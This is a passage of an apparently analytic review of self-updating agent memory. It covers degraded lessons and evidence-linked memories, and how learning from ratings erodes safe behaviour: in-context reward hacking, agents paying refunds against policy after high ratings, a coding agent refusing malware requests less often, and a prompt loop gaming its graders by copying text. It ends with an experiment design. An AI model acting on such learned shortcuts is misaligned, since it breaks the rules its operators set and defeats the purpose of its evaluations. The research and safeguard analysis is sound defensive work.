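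Over-general rules can also look well supported. ExpeL keeps a vote count for each rule. One rule started with 28 votes and gave specific advice for tasks such as examining an object under a lamp. After 200 updates it had 99 votes, and its opening advice was to prioritise actions that directly advance the current subgoal, which any agent would already do. Each edit adds to the count, which doesn't reset when the edit replaces the rule's content, so the 99 votes mostly reflected how often the model had changed the rule rather than how useful it was.

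### Which part of an update does the damage

Some of these failures occur even when the agent learns from correct solutions. The same study tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids, and the model solved all of them without memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions and had it distil lessons from them. Accuracy was still 100% after 50 rounds when each update covered the whole set, but fell to 52.6% (10 of 19) by the tenth round when the model updated its memory after each puzzle. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, apparently a mix-up of failures and successes.) In ten repetitions with a wider set of 33 puzzles, accuracy fell less, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5%.

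Another experiment limited what an update could do:

| Permitted update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved examples without distilling them | 76.6% |

Banning rewriting in place gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons from the model as it wrote new ones gained another 20. The researchers call rewriting the most damaging part, but these figures fit at least as well with the explanation that seeing the old lessons does more damage. A model that reads a mistaken lesson may interpret the next run in light of it, so adding entries one at a time is only a partial protection. Even the best set of lessons scored 6.6 points below the examples, which suggests that some information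 was lost when the model first summarised them.

Newer models had similar trouble when they ran in a coding agent with full control over their memory:

| Model | No memory | Best score | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring the decline from the best score exaggerates it, because a peak picked afterwards is partly luck. Comparing the final score with the score without memory is fairer. By that measure, the results are mixed. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points lower, GLM 5.2 ended level, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points ahead.

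The paper recommends keeping raw runs and distilling lessons sparingly. But the "logs" in its main comparison with ACE and other systems were summaries, each covering one run. On ALFWorld, these summaries raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 54% to 90%, while ACE without correct answers reached 79% and Agent Workflow Memory 65%. Summarising a run once therefore seems much less harmful than merging many runs and rewriting the result. However, ACE did better on AppWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 74% with ACE and at most 70% with any set of summaries.

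### Lessons with links to their evidence

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* describes WikiTrace, a system that never edits a lesson after writing it and lets the agent check where the lesson came from. For each past run, a model explains why the run succeeded or failed and writes up to three lessons. Each lesson includes what to do, when it applies and whether the run succeeded, with links to the explanation and the full log.

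On a new task, the agent gets all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past runs. It can also search the logs, which are in read-only files. Its prompt tells it to open a lesson's source log if the lesson lacks a detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and to check the logs again whenever an action fails. In one Minecraft crafting task, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the log of the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no logs followed the wrong lesson and failed.

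The researchers separate the help that memory gives from the harm:

$$\text{Gain} = P(\text{success with memory} \mid \text{failure without})$$

$$\text{Regression} = P(\text{failure with memory} \mid \text{success without})$$

The outcome "without" is the majority result of three runs without memory. These are averages over eight sets of tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Memory | Average score | Regression |
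|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% when run again |
| Lessons without links | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons with links | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The links cut regression by 2 points, nearly a third of the 6.5% seen with unlinked lessons. Some of that 6.5% came from variation in the agent's actions between runs, not from memory. An agent without memory failed 9.7% of the same tasks on a second try because of this variation, so by this measure the unlinked lessons caused no net degradation.

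Counting individual failures gives a better idea of the harm. A language model judge examined tasks that the agent solved in all three runs without memory but failed with it. The judge traced 38 failures to a remembered item when the lessons had no links, and 28 when they did. Failures due to wrong or misapplied lessons, which a source log can expose, fell from 26 to 13. However, the judge relied on the agent's written reasoning, which may not show what caused its actions.

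The instruction to check lessons may explain some of the improvement that the paper attributes to the source runs, because the agents without links didn't receive that instruction either. In the simulated text worlds, agents using WikiTrace scored higher than agents with unlinked lessons, even in runs where they never opened a source. The instruction may have made them more selective, since they reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons in those runs. A fair control would be an agent that is told to doubt its lessons but isn't given the logs of the source runs.

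Access to the logs probably helps too. When the agent opened one, it changed its plan 43% of the time, and in those cases its lead over the agent with unlinked lessons was larger. The cost per task was only 17% higher. WikiTrace doesn't edit its lessons, so the experiment concerns lessons that were wrong from the start, not damage from repeated rewriting. To apply the idea to the merged heating lesson, a system would have to link that lesson to both the boiling run and the melting run, so the agent could see that neither involved cooling.

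### Testing edits before keeping them

Most of the systems above accept an edit without testing it, so one could object that the problem is careless acceptance, not rewriting itself. Skill∞ is good evidence for this, because its tested revisions did better on average than skills written by people. GEPA, a prompt-improvement method that Zhang and colleagues compared with ACE, also tests candidate prompts. In that comparison, it tested them on 57 tasks that it hadn't used to write them.

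Deleting one entry from an agent's memory can reveal a serious fault. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* describes an agent in an online-shopping simulation whose memory held eight workflows. One was an instruction to continue to the next page of results until a suitable product appeared, without defining "suitable". Deleting it raised the number of fully correct purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 18 to 23 with GPT-5-mini. Clicks to further pages of results fell by more than half with both models. These are single runs, but the drop in clicks makes it likely that the workflow was hurting performance. The ordinary update process never tried removing it. Two rounds later it was still there, and the model had added eight more workflows that largely repeated the others.

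Such a test would probably also catch a sudden collapse like the one on AppWorld, but gradual losses are harder to detect. With 57 test tasks, each task is worth almost 2 percentage points, so an edit that lowers the true success rate by 1 point will usually go unnoticed. A system could accept 20 such edits in a row, especially if it compares each version only with the one before. Comparing new versions with the original as well would help.

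An average can also hide a loss in a small group of tasks. Suppose 90% of the test tasks require heating and 10% require freezing, and the merged heating lesson raises success on heating tasks by 10 points but lowers it on freezing tasks by 30. The average rises by 6 points, so the system keeps the edit. Reporting gains and regressions separately would reveal the loss, but only if the test includes freezing tasks.

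The choice of test tasks also affects which problems a system can detect. When the ARC-AGI researchers repeatedly gave an agent puzzles of one kind, it continued to do well on exact repeats, but its performance collapsed on simple variations. A system that tested its edits only on the original puzzles would have missed the drop. Similarly, Eko's false belief about placing blocks would survive testing if the test tasks could be completed by throwing the blocks.

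Testing only the final score also doesn't show whether the memory is sound. When the same researchers used GEPA to improve the instructions of an agent with a faulty memory, GEPA recovered part of the lost accuracy by adding an instruction to distrust the memory, but the false lessons remained in the store. If the score counts only completed tasks, an edit that removes a slow safety check may well pass.

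## How learning from past results can weaken safe behaviour

An agent can learn to break rules from accurate records of its own successes, even if nobody tampers with its memory. A program that saves whatever scored well also saves the shortcuts that raised the score. Xiong and colleagues found that agents tend to copy what they retrieve. An agent that retrieves these shortcuts may therefore repeat them.

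### How refunds multiply

In an invented example, a shop's policy allows refunds only for faulty goods, but some customers ask for a refund because they have changed their minds. 40% of these customers rate the conversation highly when the shop's customer-service agent explains the policy, compared with 90% when it gives the refund anyway. The program stores each highly rated conversation as a success and shows the agent stored successes in later conversations.

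At first the agent pays 10% of the time. In 1,000 such conversations, it pays in 100 and explains the policy in 900. The store gains 90 refunds and 360 explanations, so refunds make up 20% of the recorded successes. If the agent follows that mix, it pays 20% of the time in the next round, and the ratings select refunds again. In general,

$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = \frac{h_{\text{refund}}}{h_{\text{explain}}}\cdot\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

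where p is the share of these conversations that end in a refund in round k, and h is the share of customers who give a high rating after each action. The odds of a refund grow by a factor of 2.25 each round, which takes the refund rate from 10% to 20%, 36%, 56%, 74% and then 87%.

A real agent won't copy the mix exactly, and the rate rises more slowly if older entries stay in the store. But whether the rate rises or falls depends only on which action earns more high ratings. The refund policy doesn't affect this, because the ratings don't measure whether the agent followed it.

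Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described in-context reward hacking, in which a model does this during use, with its weights unchanged. Repeated feedback increased both the target score and harmful side effects.

### A coding agent that refused less often

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term misevolution for harmful changes that result from an agent's own learning. One of their experiments used a coding agent running the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. Over three rounds, the agent worked on 50 ordinary software problems and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious programs, such as spyware and ransomware, with and without the stored experience. In a further test, they told it to treat memories as references and decide independently:

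| Outcome | No experience | With experience | With experience and the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

With the stored experience, the model refused 87 of 160 requests, down from 159, and the number of successful attacks rose from one to 33. In the other 40 cases, the model did not refuse but the attack was not counted as successful, presumably because the model's code was faulty or incomplete.

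The agent had practised on ordinary software problems and had never earned a high score for malware, so the refund loop can't explain this result. One possibility is that the memory contained many examples of completing a request and few or none of refusing one. The prompts also differed. The model was always told that it was a helpful coding assistant, but when it was given experience, it was also invited to use strategies from successful tasks to complete the current one. That invitation alone may have made it less likely to refuse.

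### Following the ratings

Shao and colleagues tested the effect of ratings more directly, with 40 cases they wrote about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw three successful and three failed past interactions before answering a new request. The customer-service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more and listed how often each available action had succeeded. One customer asked only about the exchange policy, but an agent that followed the ratings might offer a refund the customer had not requested.

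The seven models tested gave unsafe responses in 71.8% of cases on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate and GPT-5 the lowest. In one medical case, Gemini reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Telling the agents to treat memories as references lowered the average to 51.4%.

The researchers observed no unsafe responses from any model running without memory. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of memory because, according to the printed instructions, the model that judged the responses had to decide whether memory led the agent to an inappropriate decision. If the judge applied the same question to agents without memory, it would almost have to answer no. A human also judged the responses, so the high rates of unsafe responses with memory are less likely to be an artefact.

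### A sudden change after one refund

The hand-written cases show how an agent reacts to a biased memory. To study how an agent acquires one, Shao and colleagues had a service agent running Qwen2.5-72B hold 100 conversations with simulated customers. The program stored each rating, and every ten rounds the researchers tested the agent on ten requests. The agent's safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had paid an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings.

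The list of success rates in the prompt may explain why the change was so abrupt. An action that was tried once and rated highly has a success rate of 100%, while an explanation that succeeded 30 times in 50 has a rate of only 60%. An agent that compares the percentages will switch to the new action after a single success, much faster than in the refund example.

The exact round means little because the study ran only one simulated history, with ten test requests at each check. The simulated customers could also be extreme. One printed prompt has a customer give a high score only if a salesperson lies about a drone, for example by calling it waterproof. The study therefore shows that bad ratings can change an agent's behaviour, but not how often real customers' ratings do so.

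### Tests on newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory test on eleven newer models, again with 40 cases. The two studies come from the same laboratory and share several authors, so this is not an independent replication. These are the average rates of unsafe responses over the eleven models:

| Field | No memory | Biased memory | Biased memory with a safety prompt |
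|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

With memory, the rates of unsafe responses are about as high as in the earlier study, so newer models still have the problem. But agents without memory already gave unsafe responses in nearly half of the sales cases, so memory accounts for only part of the 81% there. In customer service, memory accounts for almost all of the unsafe responses.

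Models also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field, with or without memory. GPT-5.2 was unsafe in every sales and service case with memory, and the safety prompt reduced its rate of unsafe responses to zero in sales but didn't change it in service. Two other models became slightly less safe in sales with the prompt, but each field had only about ten cases, so a change of 20 points represents two cases. All eleven models were available by January 2026, so these results don't cover models released later that year.

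Reusing stored programs can be unsafe too. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer data and later reused it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which can help identify a patient. The average unsafe rate was 65.5% across 25 pairs of tasks in which the agent could build a tool in the first task and reuse it in the second. Liu and colleagues found rates from 24% to 56%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 40%, despite its perfect record in the memory test. These rates don't show how much harm the reuse caused, because an agent that wrote a new program for the second task might have made the same mistake.

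### Bad content, bad ratings and long context

Stored experience could make an agent less safe in at least three ways. The memory may contain harmful advice, the score may reward the wrong behaviour, or the length of the added text alone may weaken the effect of the model's safety training.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about ratings. The study tested nine models on 108 questions in fields such as health and finance, and on 83 workflow tasks with simulated apps. Each memory mixed correct entries with misleading ones. For example, a misleading entry might suggest coffee for a headache because it once relieved someone's migraine, or a stored workflow might share a document without checking who should see it. After each of three rounds, the program added the agent's response to the memory. In one condition, it also added feedback from a simulated user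 who praised risky shortcuts and criticised safe responses that took more time or effort.

These are the average unsafe rates:

| Tasks and feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no feedback | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| Questions, biased feedback | 76% | 84% | 86% |
| Workflows, no feedback | 76% | 82% | 84% |
| Workflows, biased feedback | 75% | 86% | 90% |

By the last round, biased feedback had raised the unsafe rate by about 10 percentage points on questions and 6 on workflows. Both conditions used the same requests and started with the same memory, and the program added responses to it in both, so memory length is unlikely to explain the difference. The effect was larger for some models. On questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate in the last round was 80% with biased feedback and 55% without it.

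Xie and colleagues also removed the memory altogether for some of the models. These are the unsafe rates without feedback, averaged over the three rounds:

| Tasks and model | No memory | Mixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% | 59% |
| Questions, Qwen3-Next-80B | 56% | 81% |
| Questions, Qwen3-32B | 63% | 89% |
| Workflows, Qwen3-Next-80B | 83% | 81% |
| Workflows, Qwen3-32B | 84% | 84% |

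Memory made a large difference on questions but almost none on workflows. Both Qwen models acted unsafely about as often without bad workflows in memory, which weakens the claim that those workflows cause the unsafe actions. The tasks contained traps, such as tools that returned private information the agent was supposed to leave out. The later requests also seem to have been harder, because the rates without memory rose by about 11 points from the first round to the last. Accumulated memory therefore probably doesn't explain most of the rise in the workflow rows without feedback.

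Harmful content in the memory could explain the drop in safety on questions, but so could context length, because removing the memory also shortens the context. Comparing the mixed memory with one of the same length that contains only correct entries would separate the two effects. Length is a less likely explanation in the hand-written cases, because the agent saw only six past interactions and its errors followed the actions they favoured. But these cases don't separate the effect of the misleading examples from that of the ratings attached to them.

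In the coding experiment, harmful content is an unlikely cause because the memories came from ordinary programming. The cause could still be any of the longer context, the one-sided examples and the added invitation. Comparing the two prompts can't separate these explanations, and none of the results above isolates the effect of length. A placebo memory with the same invitation would provide the missing comparison.

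### How OpenAI's example loop works

OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents* is a tutorial that shows how builders can automate the rewriting of an agent's instructions. The agent summarises sections of a document that a drug developer might submit to a regulator. Four automatic graders score each summary from 0 to 1:

| Grader | What earns a high score | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical names | The summary includes the exact names in the section | 0.80 |
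| Length | The summary is close to 100 words | 0.85 |
| Text similarity | The embeddings of the summary and the section are similar | 0.85 |
| Model as judge | The summary keeps the important technical facts | 0.85 |

The program accepts a summary if at least three graders pass it or their average score is at least 0.85. Otherwise, a second model reads the prompt, the section, the summary and the graders' complaints, and writes a new prompt. The agent gets up to three attempts per section. The program numbers each version of the prompt so that the builder can restore an earlier one.

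In the published run, the prompt went through five revisions on the first five sections. OpenAI concludes that the method worked, although the final prompt tells the summariser, "Do NOT paraphrase, summarize, interpret", and asks for output identical to the source in content and structure.

The scoring helps explain why the loop adopted a summariser that was instructed not to summarise. A complete copy would contain every chemical name, match the source text perfectly and probably satisfy the judge. If the section had at least 220 words, the copy would score zero for length but still pass the other three graders and average 0.75. The last section in the run scored exactly 0.750, though other combinations of scores could give the same average. The graders aren't solely responsible, because the second model also had standing instructions to write a prompt that forbids paraphrase and omission.

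The run also provides no evidence that the final prompt was better than the original. The original averaged 0.805 on the first section, and the final version averaged 0.802 on three other sections. The program never compared them on the same text. OpenAI says the program chooses the version with the highest total score, which favours a prompt used for more sections.

OpenAI presents the loop as a simplified example. For real use, it recommends more guardrails, human approval of new prompts and regular tests on data that the loop has not used. None of the four graders checks whether an instruction is safe. OpenAI's related tutorial, *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, describes an agent that analyses a fictional company in five recorded runs. People and a model comment on the runs, and the system generates tests and checks the agent against them. Tests built only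 from such runs may miss hazards that did not occur during the runs.

### Safeguards for self-written instructions

Builders can keep some rules in a file that the agent isn't permitted to edit. For the shop's agent, one such rule could be that refunds require a recorded fault. The separate file would protect this rule from OpenAI's loop, in which the second model rewrites the whole prompt each time. Shao and colleagues recommend that any attempt to change an agent's basic goals or safety limits trigger a human review, but they did not test this.

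A protected rule can still have too little effect on what the agent does. The nearest evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who added safety guidelines to the system prompt, where stored experience could not overwrite them. In the last round with biased feedback, the guidelines lowered the unsafe rate from 86% to 70% on questions, but only from 90% to 87% on workflows. Having the payment program itself reject unjustified refunds would therefore be safer.

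Xie and colleagues also gave agents a tool for replacing misleading memory entries, in addition to the guidelines. In the same conditions, the unsafe rate fell further, to 50% on questions and 82% on workflows. For questions, the agents could also search the web, which probably helped. Without biased feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower unsafe rate with these tools and the misleading memory than with no memory (19% against 27% in the first round). However, an agent that can edit its memory may "correct" a true entry because of a false belief.

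Builders can also test each edit on held-out tasks, including safety cases, before accepting it. For the shop, the safety cases should include customers who aren't entitled to a refund and will be annoyed to hear it. The scorer should check the agent's action against the policy and ignore the customer's rating, or the test will reward the same shortcut as the feedback. The collapse at round 60 shows that even ten fixed requests can reveal a large change. In that experiment, however, the researchers used the test only to observe the change, not to block updates.

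An edit that fails a safety case should be rejected whatever its other scores are. If a builder added a safety grader to OpenAI's four graders, a prompt could fail the safety grader and still be accepted, because it would have passed the other four, or 80% of the total. A missing result should also count as a failure. In another published run, the program stopped waiting for one evaluation to finish, and the next line of the log records a pass.

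The test cases must also be ones the loop hasn't used. In a later example with GEPA, OpenAI validates on a tenth of the training sections without removing them from the training set, so they aren't held out.

Finally, builders can save every version of the memory and instructions, along with the runs that led to each change, and go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. OpenAI's code includes a function for this, but it deletes all later versions from the history, including the one that caused the problem. When every attempt on a section fails, OpenAI's loop keeps the latest prompt for the next section rather than automatically going back to an earlier one. Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log and a return point that has passed safety checks, though their experiments tested neither.

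Restoring an old prompt would not be enough to fix the shop's agent if the highly rated refunds were still in its memory store, since the agent could learn the same habit from them again. The builder would also have to roll back the memory store and remove any lessons the agent had since derived from those conversations. None of this would recover the money already refunded, which is a good reason to test an edit before the agent uses it with customers.

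## How to design a test of behaviour change

None of the experiments so far combines a placebo memory, edits to the lesson, uncued requests and a changed environment. The design below combines all four to test one behaviour of a coding agent. A migration is a change to the structure of a database, such as a new column for postcodes. If the agent deploys (puts into live use) code that needs the new column before anyone has applied the migration, the service breaks. Suppose an agent has made this mistake once, and its memory store now contains the lesson "Before deploying, run the migration check." The team wants to know whether the agent will run the check next time.

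### The trigger, the action and the exceptions

In this invented project, the migration check is a command that compares the live database with the structure the new code expects and lists what the database is missing. The trigger is any request that leads the agent to deploy code that uses the database. The action is to run the check before the first deployment command and to deploy only if the check passes.

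The check also locks the database for two minutes, so running it is sometimes wrong. Publishing the documentation website, for example, doesn't require the check because the site doesn't use the database. During an outage, a user may ask the agent to restore yesterday's release, and if no migration has run since then, the check only prolongs the outage. The test needs such cases to catch an agent that runs the check before every action. The cases can also vary in how strongly they tempt the agent to run the check. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes five levels of request, each drawing more attention than the last to whatever the agent associates with its memory. A mild version would ask the agent to publish the documentation, and a stronger one would ask it to publish the page about database migrations.

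A program can score the action from the command log. It should count a check only if the agent ran it on the same release and database that it then deployed to, since a check of the practice database doesn't show the state of the live one. The tester records separately whether the release worked. In many tasks somebody will already have applied the migration, so an agent that skips the check will succeed by luck, and success rates alone won't show most of the difference between agents. *Demystifying Agent Skills* gives a similar reason for recording the two separately, having found that opening the right skill was neither necessary nor sufficient for completing a task.

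### Six versions of the memory

The agent should acquire the lesson itself, by breaking a practice service and repairing it, because agents respond differently to histories that researchers write for them. The tester then freezes the store, so that nothing the agent does during the test can change it, and prepares six conditions, or arms:

| Arm | What the agent receives | Rival explanation it tests |
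|---|---|---|
| No memory | The usual prompt with an empty memory section | The model would have run the check anyway |
| Own memory | The store as the agent left it | None; this is the condition under test |
| Placebo | Unrelated entries of the same number, length and format | Any added text would have had this effect |
| Lesson erased | The agent's store without any trace of the lesson | Other entries in the store caused the change |
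| Lesson reversed | The agent's store with "Deploy first, then run the migration check" | Mentioning the check is enough, whatever the advice |
| Direct instruction | An empty memory section, with the rule in the user's request | The agent can't run the check or won't follow the rule |

The prompt in the first arm keeps its memory section, as the baseline in *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does, so that the arms differ only in what the section contains. The paper's results also show why this arm can't replace the placebo. Retrieving more entries helped models answer questions about long conversations but made agents worse at choosing actions. Comparing a lesson with no memory at all therefore mixes the benefit of the lesson with the harm of the extra text, and a useful lesson could appear to do nothing.

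The placebo has to match the lesson in format as well as length. *Demystifying Agent Skills* reports that an agent running GPT-5.3-Codex completed 59% of the tasks in one benchmark without stored experience, 45% with a workflow memory built from five successful runs, and 75% with a skill built from the same five runs. If the lesson were a skill and the placebo a workflow, a gap of this size could come from the difference in format.

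Fully erasing a lesson means deleting the log of the failed deployment and every later entry derived from it. The agent may also have left traces outside its memory, such as a comment in the deployment script. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish the history an agent sees from the state of its environment. They cite the ChainSWE experiment, in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task began with a corrected code project, but 36.5% when they inherited the project from their own earlier work. Every run in every arm should therefore start from the same clean copy of the project.

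A restored copy of a test environment can behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of an environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then ran a fixed script from each one, with no model involved. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases at a low failure rate and 20 at a higher one. The snapshots had not recorded the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. The migration test needs tools to fail equally often in every arm, but it doesn't need exact repetition. The tester can check this by counting the failures in each arm. Running the arms in random order also prevents a change at the model's provider from affecting only one of them.

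The reversed lesson is the hardest arm to interpret. If the agent checks first as often with the reversed lesson as with the real one, the topic alone may have prompted it, or a capable model may have sensibly disregarded the reversed advice as dangerous. The erased arm helps distinguish these explanations, because an agent that disregards the reversed lesson should check about as often as one with no lesson, while an agent prompted by the topic should check more often. The reversed arm must run against a simulated service, because an agent that follows the reversed lesson will break things.

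A direct instruction may not produce a behaviour as often as other methods can. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) asked agents with increasing firmness to verify their answers to scientific tasks. The share of runs in which an agent compared its answer with reference data rose only from 19% to 22%. That share roughly tripled when the agents had a tool that scored their answers, although calls to the tool account for part of the increase. "Run the migration check" names one command and is easier to follow than a request to verify. Still, if agents follow it in only 60% of runs, the tester should judge the memory against that rate, and the team should consider a deployment tool that blocks unchecked releases.

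### Keeping everything else the same

The edited stores are useful only if they differ from the original in the intended way. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a good model in *SkillJuror*, which tested whether the layout of a skill matters when its content stays the same. For each task, they had a model rewrite the existing skill as one long file, then reorganise that file into a short main file with supporting files that the agent could open when needed. Deriving one version from the other made accidental differences less likely than writing each from scratch. They checked automatically for lost commands and constraints. They also had a model judge every version against a list of criteria, and people reviewed the 3 objections it raised in 968 judgements.

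The agent, GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness, then attempted 82 tasks five times in each of three conditions:

| | No skill | One file | Short main file with supporting files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 119 of 410 | 172 of 410 | 189 of 410 |
| Skill files used per run | – | 1.18 | 3.85 |
| Times the agent put skill content to use, per run | – | 1.33 | 3.92 |

The difference of 17 passes is about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of 6 points, so it could be chance. The agent's behaviour changed much more. On a planet-detection task, for instance, the agent made good use of the supporting files on analysis methods, but passed three times out of five instead of all five.

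However, these counts favour the version with more files. An agent can't open four files if the skill has only one, and reading one long file counts once even if it contains advice that would count several times if split across files. The migration test avoids this problem by counting an action that is equally available in every arm. How often the agent opens its memory is worth recording, but it isn't the outcome being tested.

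The tester can apply Chen and colleagues' method to the edited stores by deriving each one from the agent's own store, comparing the two line by line, and having someone who doesn't know the purpose of the edit look for other changes in meaning. If the agent's memory turns out to work, the tester can use the same method to find out which wording works best.

### Choosing the tasks

A task can't show whether an agent used its memory if memory makes no difference to the result. Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026) therefore tested each task before accepting it into *DolphinBench*, a benchmark of 600 tasks for the assistants of three fictional people. Each person has a message history of about 500,000 tokens. In one message, a startup's chief executive mentions still going to Blue Bottle when out early. The later request is "I'm out early. Please order one small latte for pickup." The assistant passes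 only if it places the order at Blue Bottle, and the request doesn't indicate that a preference exists.

Before accepting a task, Rathi and colleagues ran it four times with GPT-5.6-Luna. The model had to pass both runs with the relevant old messages and fail both runs without them. They also checked that missing information had caused the failures, and avoided phrases such as "the way I usually do it".

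This screening makes the results easier to interpret. The best agent, which also ran GPT-5.6-Luna, passed 70.7% of the tasks. Since the model had solved every task twice when given the right messages, most of the agent's failures probably came from not finding the information or not using it. The same inference doesn't hold for the other models in the study, because the tasks weren't screened with them. Rathi and colleagues work for Mem0, whose memory system the best agent used, so the ranking of memory systems needs independent confirmation, but the screening rule is useful regardless of the ranking.

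For the migration test, the tester would paste the lesson into the context for two runs and leave it out for two. This screening is coarse, because an agent that runs the check 20% of the time without memory will skip it twice in a row 64% of the time, so many such tasks will pass. The screening runs without the lesson can't also serve as the no-memory arm. Tasks are kept only if the agent skipped the check in those runs, so the baseline would be zero. Cases where the check is wrong need the opposite screening, in which the agent should leave the check out when the full rule and its exceptions are in the context.

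The test should include both near and far tasks. Near tasks, such as "Get the new invoice layout out to customers today", involve other features of the project in which the agent learned the lesson. Far tasks come from a project with a different programming language and deployment tool, where the equivalent check has another name. *EngramBench* (Tan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle for far tasks as "capability overlap without solution overlap", meaning that the agent needs the same ability but can't copy the old answer. It also traces requirements in the new tasks to episodes in the learning tasks where the agent could have acquired the ability. Without this, a failure might only mean the agent never had the chance to learn what it needed.

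### Later tests and safety cases

Every run begins in a fresh session, with nothing in the context from the learning phase. The request does not mention migrations, checks, caution or the earlier failure. The tester scores the first attempt. In separate sessions, the tester asks the agent what it should do before a deployment, and repeats some tasks, adding "and remember what went wrong last time" to the request. These sessions show whether the agent can use the lesson when reminded.

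A text file doesn't fade, so a delay matters only because of what happens during it. The agent should do about 200 unrelated tasks while its memory system adds, merges and deletes entries as usual. The tester then freezes the store again and repeats the near tasks. If the agent checks less often, the tester can use the log of prompts to find out whether the lesson has disappeared, been reworded or is no longer retrieved. The tester should also repeat the no-memory arm at the same time to find out whether the model itself has changed.

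In the last test, a new version of the deployment tool replaces the check with a command that has a different name. The old command still runs and reports no problems, but it no longer checks the database. The tool's help text describes the change, so an agent that reads it can find the new command. If the agent without memory finds the new command more often than the agent with memory, the lesson has become a disadvantage.

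Every arm should include safety cases, because a memory can improve one habit and damage another. In one case, the check fails and the user urges the agent to deploy anyway. In another, the check offers an automatic repair of the live database, which the agent has no permission to make. In a third, the agent lacks the database password and finds a colleague's password in a file. A low number of failures is only weakly reassuring. An agent that commits no unsafe act in 60 independent runs could still have a true rate of unsafe runs as high as about 5%.

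### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the agent runs the check in 20% of runs without the lesson, and the team would care about a rise to 40%. Two choices determine the number of runs. The significance level, here 5%, is how often the test would report a difference if there were none. The power, here 80%, is how often it would detect a real rise of this size. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent runs per arm:

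$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here p₁ is 0.2, p₂ is 0.4 and p̄ is their average, 0.3. The numerator is (1.27 + 0.53)², or about 3.25, and dividing by 0.04 gives 81.2, so each arm needs 82 runs.

Repeated runs of one task aren't independent, however. Some tasks make the check an obvious step and others bury it, so five runs of one task tend to resemble one another. The within-task correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if a task's earlier runs give no information about its next one, and 1 if a task always produces the same result. With m runs per task, the required number of runs grows by the design effect:

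$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$$

Multiplying 82 by 2.2 gives about 181 runs per arm. At five runs per task, this requires 37 tasks, or 185 runs per arm. The six arms together need 1,110 runs for the near tasks and another 1,110 for the far tasks.

The value of 0.3 is a guess, and the number of tasks needed depends heavily on it. At 0.7, the migration test would need 63 tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on the GAIA research questions. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in agents' memories, reports only 0.077. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a pilot had suggested 92 runs per arm, but the design effects in the main experiment ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so the planned power no longer applied. A small pilot with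 several runs per task is the best protection against planning with a wrong value.

Mustahsan and colleagues show that adding tasks helps more than adding runs per task. With one run per task, 82 tasks would be enough, and each arm would need fewer than half as many runs as with five runs per task. But each new task takes time to write and screen, while an extra run takes only computing time, so five runs per task is a reasonable compromise.

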